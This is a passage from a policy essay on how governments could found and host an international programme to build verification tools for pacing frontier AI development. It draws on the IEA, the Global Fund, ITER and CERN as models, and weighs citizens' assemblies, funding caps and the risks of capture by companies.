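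A government could also start a programme alone. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of developing human-level AI, and proposes seven safety features for the project. One is a dedicated verification project that would develop ways, including controls built into chips, to check compliance with future agreements, and would seek international collaboration on standards.

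Such a project doesn't depend on nationalising AI development. The Department of Energy could open one at a national laboratory under existing law and invite partners once it had something to show them. Of all the designs, this could start soonest. But partners who joined late could only criticise devices Americans had already designed. China would have better reasons to take part if it ran a similar project and the two countries exchanged prototypes for each to attack. A neutral body would then have to keep the test results and any shared equipment, a much smaller task than any of these designs gives to a new organisation.

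### How a hosted programme works

A neutral body of that size could start as a programme hosted by an existing organisation, since it doesn't need its own payroll department. In energy security and global health, some hosting arrangements have lasted a long time and others have ended fairly quickly.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is part of the OECD. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States wanted oil-importing countries to share supplies in an emergency. Governments met in Washington in February 1974, and the OECD's council set up the agency on 15 November. Three days later, 16 countries signed a treaty that obliged them to hold and share oil. They applied it provisionally until it entered into force in January 1976. Because the OECD had set up the agency by a quick decision of its own, the secretariat was at work before countries had finished ratifying the treaty.

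The IEA's own Governing Board sets its policy. Each country has the same number of basic votes, plus others based on its oil consumption, so the United States began with by far the most. The board appoints the executive director, whom the OECD's secretary-general must propose or approve. The staff are OECD employees but answer to the agency, and its budget is formally part of the OECD's, although only IEA members pay for it. The other countries went ahead without France, which disliked the American plan, abstained when the OECD voted and didn't join until 1992.

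However, only OECD members can be full members of the IEA. China became an "association country" in 2015, with no vote, although it had become one of the world's largest oil consumers. A pacing programme with the same rule would be useless, because China could not be a full member. The OECD houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force without requiring the task force's members to join the OECD, and it could offer a pacing programme similar terms. China might still object to a secretariat of OECD employees in Paris, but it has accepted that arrangement as a member of the task force, which works to combat money laundering.

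### Why the Global Fund left the World Health Organization

The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began with several institutions sharing its administration. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a large new fund in April 2001. Its board first met in January 2002 and approved the first grants that April, a year after Annan's call. The Fund got started considerably faster than the UN's AI panel, and its work involved moving substantial sums of money.

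The fund was a Swiss foundation, so it had legal personality from the beginning. It was not ready to run an international workforce, so it bought administrative services from the World Health Organization (WHO). The work was divided as follows:

- **Board:** donor and recipient governments, nonprofits, companies and private foundations had votes. The WHO had a seat but no vote.
- **Money:** the World Bank held donors' contributions as trustee and paid them out on the fund's instructions.
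- **Staff:** employees worked for the fund but had WHO contracts, under WHO rules on pay and recruitment.

This gave the WHO little control over grants but a lot over daily management. Employees had to follow two sets of procedures. The fund's leaders answered to their board for results, but had to take account of a much larger organisation's rules when redesigning jobs or pay. Those rules had made the quick start possible, but they became a burden as the fund grew. In 2004 the fund signed a headquarters agreement with Switzerland that gave it its own immunities, so it no longer depended on the WHO for legal protection. It ended the arrangement at the start of 2009 and took over its own employment contracts and administration.

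The fund's departure doesn't mean that choosing the WHO was a mistake, because waiting until the fund had a complete administration would have delayed treatment for people who were dying. A pacing programme could also accept a host's drawbacks to start sooner, but it would run into them earlier than the fund did. It would need to hire engineers from companies that can make an offer in days, and a UN salary scale would rule out most of those engineers. Cost-free experts, like those governments lend to the IAEA, would partly solve this.

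The programme would also have secrets that the Global Fund didn't, so ordinary shared services, the main attraction of hosting, would be a security problem for part of it. While a finance officer who processes a grant for mosquito nets learns nothing dangerous, one who processes an invoice for a particular sensor part might learn how the sensor works, and so might the host's auditors and computer administrators.

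### What the hosting agreement must settle

The host and the programme should agree on these points before the first employee starts:

- **The director.** The programme's board should choose and dismiss the director. The host can check that the procedure was fair, but a host that can reject any candidate controls the programme in practice.
- **Instructions from the host's members.** Governments that belong to the host but not to the programme should have no power to redirect the work. Without this protection, China could inherit opponents from the OECD, or the United States could inherit them from the UN.
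- **Hiring.** The agreement should set out which rules on pay and recruitment the programme can replace, how long hiring may take, and who decides whether someone borrowed from a government may see sensitive work.
- **Money.** Contributions need a separate account that the host cannot use to cover its own shortages. The host's fee should be fixed in advance, and purchases of chips or sensors shouldn't wait for a committee designed to approve office furniture.
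- **Secrets.** The programme needs premises and computers that the host's staff cannot enter or administer. If auditors have to see restricted records, the two sides should agree in advance on who they are and what they may report.
- **Leaks and lawsuits.** A developer will ask who signs the confidentiality agreement, who pays if the programme loses its data, and whether the host would waive immunity or accept arbitration. "The host will consider it at the time" is not an answer that a company's lawyers will accept.
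- **Leaving.** Either side should be able to end the arrangement with enough notice to protect the work. The agreement should already say who gets the devices, test results and software, and whether staff contracts move too.

People starting a hosted programme usually give too little thought to the terms for leaving its host. A programme can survive a change of host, as the Stop TB Partnership did when it moved in 2015 from the WHO, which had housed it since 2001, to the UN's project-services office. But a programme that develops pacing tools would also hold knowledge of how to defeat them. If the host kept copies of that knowledge after the programme left, any member that distrusted the host would have to assume that the tools no longer worked.

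## Writing the founding terms

A hosting agreement covers only what the programme and its host owe each other. The governments behind the programme also need to agree among themselves on who belongs, who can block a decision, who pays and who owns the results. Those terms would go into a treaty or a foundation's articles for a new organisation, a resolution for a UN body, or a board decision for a technical agency such as the IAEA. A small group of governments might manage with a short memorandum.

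Two science treaties already contain much of the text the programme needs. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), is a useful model because the United States, China and Russia all signed it. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which set up the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has better rules on money and partial membership. Neither laboratory exists to check on companies or keep rivals' secrets, so the programme needs other models for terms covering those tasks.

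### Members and admission

ITER's members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. CERN has the same rule, except that any state that had signed up to its provisional council of 1952, or had paid into it and taken part, had a right to join. The programme needs a similar exception, because if Britain and its allies founded it and then required unanimity, any one of them could keep China out. The founding document should name the United States and China and give each the right to join at any time before a fixed date. The Netherlands and South Korea should have the same right because of their companies' records on chips. Taiwan is harder to include, since China would not sign a text that treats it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

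Each CERN member chooses which of the laboratory's programmes to join, but must join at least one of the basic ones. It pays only for those it joins and generally votes only on them. Under a similar rule, the United States could join the work on measurement and stay out of the work on decision rules.

A UN body needs no admission rule because every country already belongs, so countries would argue about seats on its board. A technical agency would have to let non-members take part on equal terms. Two governments working together can invite others when they need them.

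The programme should not copy CERN's rule that late joiners pay towards what other members have already spent. The rule is fair for an accelerator, but here it would penalise the hesitant governments whose membership would be most valuable.

### Voting and vetoes

The ITER agreement gives every member a veto over the choice of director-general, the total budget, each member's share of the costs, new members and proposed amendments. On most other questions, including the annual budget, the members try to reach consensus and otherwise vote, with votes weighted by contribution. So any member can stop ITER from becoming something that member never agreed to, but no single member has a treaty right to block a year's spending. This division would suit the programme well.

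Because Washington fears that the programme will drift from its mandate, the founding terms should make the mandate harder to change. CERN can amend its convention only if every member state accepts the amendment in writing. Under that rule, no majority could turn the programme into a regulator. A new organisation could adopt the rule, but a UN body couldn't, because a later General Assembly could vote to change the mandate. If the host were an agency whose board decides by majority, the hosting agreement would have to prevent the board from changing the programme's mandate.

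In a two-country group, each government has a veto over everything and can delay a sensor test for months just by not answering a letter. NATO takes some decisions by a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. The two governments could use the same procedure for routine technical work.

### Funding and the largest share

If the largest payer leaves, the other members have to raise their contributions by a larger percentage than its share of the budget to replace the money. For a payer that covers a fraction s of the budget, the increase is s/(1 − s). The EU pays about 45% of ITER's construction costs, so if it left, the other members would have to pay about 82% more. If its share were 25%, they would have to pay 33% more.

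CERN's council can cap the share of a programme's costs that any one state pays, and it cannot later change the cap if a participating state votes against the change. For the pacing programme, a 30% cap would let the United States and China each pay 30% and leave 40% to the other members. If either country left, the remaining members would each have to pay 43% more, which would be difficult but manageable.

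The cap on any one country's share of contributions is easiest to write for a new organisation. A UN body that relied on voluntary money would sometimes have to refuse a donation to stay under the cap. In a two-country group, the larger share can't be below 50%, so both countries should instead pay several years' contributions in advance. In a technical agency supplied by national laboratories, a country that builds every network tap controls that part of the work however little money it gives, so the cap should apply to each tool separately.

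CERN also suspends the vote of a member whose debts exceed its contributions for the current and previous years. A young programme could run out of money before that rule took effect, so it would also need a reserve.

### Staff and security clearance

ITER employs some staff directly and borrows others from its members, and all of them must refuse instructions from any government. The programme will need borrowed staff because it can't match what AI companies pay. But a contract requiring neutrality does not by itself make someone neutral if they expect to return to a weapons laboratory at home.

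No security clearance is valid in both the United States and China. NATO members accept each other's vetting of their own citizens, and a group of allies could do the same. Rivals would do better to copy the IAEA. It lets a country object to a particular inspector, but can refer repeated refusals to its Board if they obstruct inspections. Each government would vet the people it sends, and the country or company receiving them could turn down individuals without excluding everyone of their nationality. Two people from rival countries should be present whenever anyone opens a sensitive device.

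The UN's practice of recruiting from as many countries as possible would make a restricted unit hard to staff, so the resolution creating the unit would need to include an explicit exemption. In a US-Chinese working group, each side would keep its own staff. A new organisation could write the IAEA's rule into its staff regulations from the start.

### Access to company information

The programme would have to rely on governments to oblige their companies to cooperate. Its founding document can limit what staff may ask for and set out what happens after a leak. It could sensibly allow staff to request only what they need for a named test. Baker and colleagues recommend technology that checks a claim without revealing the data behind it. To reduce intrusion, they would also restrict oversight to large-scale computing.

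CERN's members may withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security. The programme will have to give its members the same right, because neither the United States nor China will sign without it. But a government could use that right to withhold records that show a tool failing, so the published report on each trial should list what the programme asked for and did not receive.

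The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for handling leaks of confidential information, though not one that would entirely reassure companies. It provides for a commission to hear disputes about confidentiality, and the director-general of its inspection organisation may waive an employee's immunity after a serious breach. But it exempts the organisation itself from liability for leaks by its staff. A new organisation could improve on this by accepting liability up to an insured amount. An existing agency would probably insist on its own confidentiality rules, and a UN body would offer arbitration. In a small group of governments, each could test the tools at its own companies and share only the results. This would protect secrets well, but the other governments would have to take the results on trust.

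### Ownership and publication of the tools

CERN must publish its results or make them generally available. The ITER agreement allows a reasonable delay so that inventors can protect their rights, and requires equal treatment for all members. Neither rule quite works for a sensor that somebody will try to defeat. Publishing the sensor's design lets everyone look for back doors, and Baker and colleagues want open-source designs for the security features of chips. But publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps people cheat.

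The founding terms could require the programme to publish designs and error rates, give members the details of a flaw while engineers repair it, and keep test questions secret until it stops using them. A developer that contributed a component would have to give up the right to withdraw it later.

A new organisation could own the tools and license them to every member on equal terms, as ITER does. A UN body could do the same, but would face demands to tell all 193 member governments about the tools' flaws. Agencies and small groups are at greater risk of losing access to the tools, because the country that built a device may still own it and could forbid its use during a dispute. They should require irrevocable licences before the work starts.

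### Whether companies may help to design the tools

Much of the knowledge the programme needs exists only in the companies it might one day help to slow down. Tony Oweke, who helped set up the UN's AI panel, told Stokel-Walker that governments and international bodies have much less expertise than the leading developers they are supposed to keep in check. An engineer who has run a large cluster knows which logs are easy to fake and which sensor would obstruct the cooling. Without advice from such engineers, the programme could spend a year developing a device that nobody can install.

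However, a developer has reason to prefer a measure on which it scores low, and might also favour a definition that a competitor would meet first. A great deal of money could depend on the choice. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) relays a Reuters report that European technology shares fell by about 2% when markets opened after Amodei's September essay, with the chip-equipment maker ASML among the hardest hit. If the essay caused even part of that fall, a measurement that triggered a real slowdown could cost investors far more.

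All of this can happen when people act in good faith. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals. According to Eunews, he worried that the pressure of the race pushes teams to skip steps in oversight. The same pressure would affect an engineer choosing between two definitions of automated research.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, has a good rule for experts who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They can attend as "invited specialists", who join the discussion but do not write the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the verdict. Developers could likewise supply records, lend engineers, host trials and comment on drafts in public. They should not choose the final measure, set its thresholds, see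 secret test questions or pay for the work, and engineers they lend should not work on results about their own employer.

The rule would be hardest to keep in a UN body like the ITU, which is used to including companies in its work. Its AI commission has more than 40 founding members, including some from Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia. In a technical agency, the hosting agreement would have to say that the rule overrides the agency's own arrangements for working with industry. In a small group, companies would lobby their own governments, where outsiders can't see it, so officials should disclose their meetings with companies and publish any drafts that companies send them. A new organisation could adopt the rule before any developer held a seat.

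### Review, closure and transfer

ITER's treaty lasts 35 years. Under Article 24, its council must set up a committee at least eight years before the treaty expires to advise on an extension. The director-general, who runs ITER, chairs the committee and so leads the inquiry into whether ITER should continue. The programme should have an outside reviewer and a much shorter life. Three years would be reasonable, with a review after 18 months and closure unless the members vote to renew.

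When a CERN programme ends, its members divide any surplus in proportion to what they have paid. Members of an AI pacing programme can't divide up knowledge of how to defeat a sensor, so the founding document has to name someone to keep it or require its destruction with witnesses from both sides.

CERN's history is a good model for moving from a provisional agreement to a treaty. European governments agreed on a provisional council in February 1952, opened the permanent convention for signature in July 1953, and brought it into force in September 1954. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* describes a planning stage and then an interim one. Governments extended the provisional agreement the day before the convention opened for signature, so the work could continue while they ratified it.

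A later treaty body on pacing could take over the programme's tools, staff and records in the same way. It should not assume that members consent to inspections, because they will have agreed only to research. If a new organisation runs the programme, it could become the treaty body, provided every member accepted the amendment to its founding terms. The General Assembly would have to approve a transfer from a UN body, and a transfer from an agency would depend on the exit terms in the hosting agreement. A small group of countries may break up over a dispute, so a country outside the group should hold copies of its test results from the start.

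### Whether the builders may decide when to use the tools

The people who build a measurement know best when to distrust it, and letting them decide on a slowdown would save time in an emergency. But after years of work on a tool, they might also be the last to admit it was wrong, and Washington would see the programme as a regulator. Baker and colleagues also point out that inspectors may be able to prove a model stayed below a limit on computing, but somebody still has to work out whether the limit makes anyone safer. For tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it, such as chips that need a licence to run, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

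The founding document should therefore limit the programme to reporting its readings and how often they are wrong. A new organisation could protect that limit by adopting CERN's amendment rule. In a UN body, the limit would last only if future General Assemblies left it in place. In an existing agency, it would depend on the hosting agreement, and in a small group of governments, it would depend on each member's veto.

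In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly to make the decisions that most people would leave to governments. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies choose ordinary people by lot, and the members hear from experts and debate before reaching a view.

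Landemore and Tang see two races, one inside the other. American companies compete with each other while the United States competes with China, and both companies and officials use China as their main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang compare each race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The hunters all prefer the stag, and one goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

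Trust matters so much in this argument because a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pacing together is worth 4 to each country, pacing alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever the other country does. A country should then pace if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. Reliable evidence that raised this estimate from 60% to 90% would change the decision without any threats.

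Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The assembly would be the witness, and the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do part of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust them, and a rival government has even less.

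Landemore has been developing the idea for years. Landemore (2023) called for global and democratic solutions in Fortune, and Democracy Without Borders reports that she and John Tasioulas suggested a citizens' assembly could replace or join OpenAI's appointed board members. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, sets out a procedure for writing a global constitution for AI. Chatbots would first ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and could produce a draft within months. Participants would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which the UN would convene. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the constitution would not be enforceable in court, but governments would face some consequences for ignoring it.

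Some evidence suggests that large deliberations are feasible. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Tech Policy Press reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024, with Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among its backers.

The stag hunt is the weakest part of the case, because it depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other side paces is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, even with a witness. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but a government will agree only if it believes in the danger. Eunews reports that Trump has dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, Bremmer (2026) finds neither the United States nor China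 willing to slow down.

Assemblies are also slow. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is broadly sympathetic to them and thinks they are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept, setting limits on emergency action in advance, and judging later whether officials behaved legitimately. They are bad at diagnosing technical incidents, including interpreting ambiguous sensor readings, because that work requires specialists, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information.

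Other critics doubt that the model is democratic enough. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's latest book, argues that her way of saving democracy would remove what makes it democratic. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation and too little on lasting democratic publics. This matters here because members who go home after a few months can't insist on their conclusions when a slowdown becomes expensive two years later.

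Independence from governments would be difficult too. The Chinese government could decide who in China may take part and what they can safely say. The quick consultation would run on chatbots owned by the companies whose pace is in dispute. Landemore concedes that the participants may be unrepresentative and that the models could distort what they say. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries.

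Xiyue's division of labour is the most convincing use of an assembly. The assembly could say in advance what kind of risk would justify a slowdown, and afterwards review what governments did. The founding document could require the programme to explain its tools to such an assembly, but the technical work shouldn't wait for one to be set up.

### An illustration with scores

The founders will have to trade some qualities for others. The scores below, from 0 (poor) to 3 (good), are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Participation means how many of the relevant governments would belong, and legitimacy means how readily outsiders would accept the results. The small group is an alliance with a British secretariat. The new organisation is one that the United States and China could both join on terms like ITER's.

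A founder who cares most about broad consent would weight the same scores differently from one who wants working tools soon. Each score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added to give a total out of 30.

| | Participation | Secrecy | Speed | Legitimacy | Technical skill | Total, consent weights | Total, speed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consent weights* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | | |
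| *Speed weights* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | | |
| New UN body | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 11 |
| IAEA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| Small group of allies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 26 |
| New organisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 17 |

The UN body drops from first place to last, and the allies rise from third to first. Small changes in the scores can also affect the ranking. If the allies scored one point higher on legitimacy, they would tie with the UN body even under the consent weights.

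Adding up scores also hides the worst problem, a missing government, because good marks elsewhere can offset it. If refusal by either the United States or China disqualified a host, the UN body would fail because of Washington's objections. The IAEA would very probably fail for the same reason, since its members would have to bring AI into an agency with inspection powers. The allies would fail because China would not trust devices that only they had tested. Only the new organisation would remain, though it came first under neither set of weights.

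It remains an option only because neither the American nor the Chinese government has refused it, which is far from consent. Eunews reports that the White House adviser David Sacks told American laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. This suggests he objects more to compulsion than to slowing down, but it isn't an offer to pay for tools. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". If both governments decided that research on pacing was the same as pacing, no host would be acceptable to them.

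The governments needed also depend on the tool. An early trial of a measurement in American companies needs only American consent, so the allies could run it.

### How the programme could fail, and the early signs

The most likely failure is that the programme holds meetings and builds nothing. The seismologists in Geneva took eight years to reach their first large test, and a pacing programme that took as long might finish after the research it was meant to measure had been automated. The members should worry if outsiders have no device or test to try after a year, especially if the staff are still writing papers on terminology. The founding document can make the second year's money conditional on a working prototype.

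A programme that has built prototypes may still test them only among allied states. A long run of passed tests is a warning sign, because skilled attackers nearly always find a weakness. Members should ask who attacked each device, whether the attackers' governments already share intelligence, and how often the attacks succeeded. No tool should count as finished until teams from both rival states have tried to defeat it and the programme has recorded the results.

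A programme usually comes to depend on one funder after making an exception to its cap on contributions. One government goes above the cap for a single year because another is late in paying, and the director then starts checking the work plan with that government before showing it to the board. A reserve that covers six months of salaries would give the programme time to find other money.

Capture by companies would be harder to spot, because each change could look like a technical improvement. Suppose the programme narrows its definition of automated research after comments from developers, and every developer's score falls. The new definition may be better, but the programme should also apply it to the old data and publish both results, along with the comments. Other warning signs are staff leaving to join a company whose measure they designed, and trials taking place only in data centres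 the companies have picked.

Finally, a tool that shows what a chip is doing can also show who is using it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. One early sign of misuse is a member asking for raw data when a pass-or-fail result would do, or for the names of a data centre's customers. Another is one side installing a device in the other's data centres but not in its own.

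Some uses in trade policy are legitimate. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries, which might suit both American sellers and Chinese buyers. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree to that openly. Without that agreement, the founding terms should restrict the use of data to the test for which the programme collected it, and let a member that discovers misuse suspend access to its sites at once.
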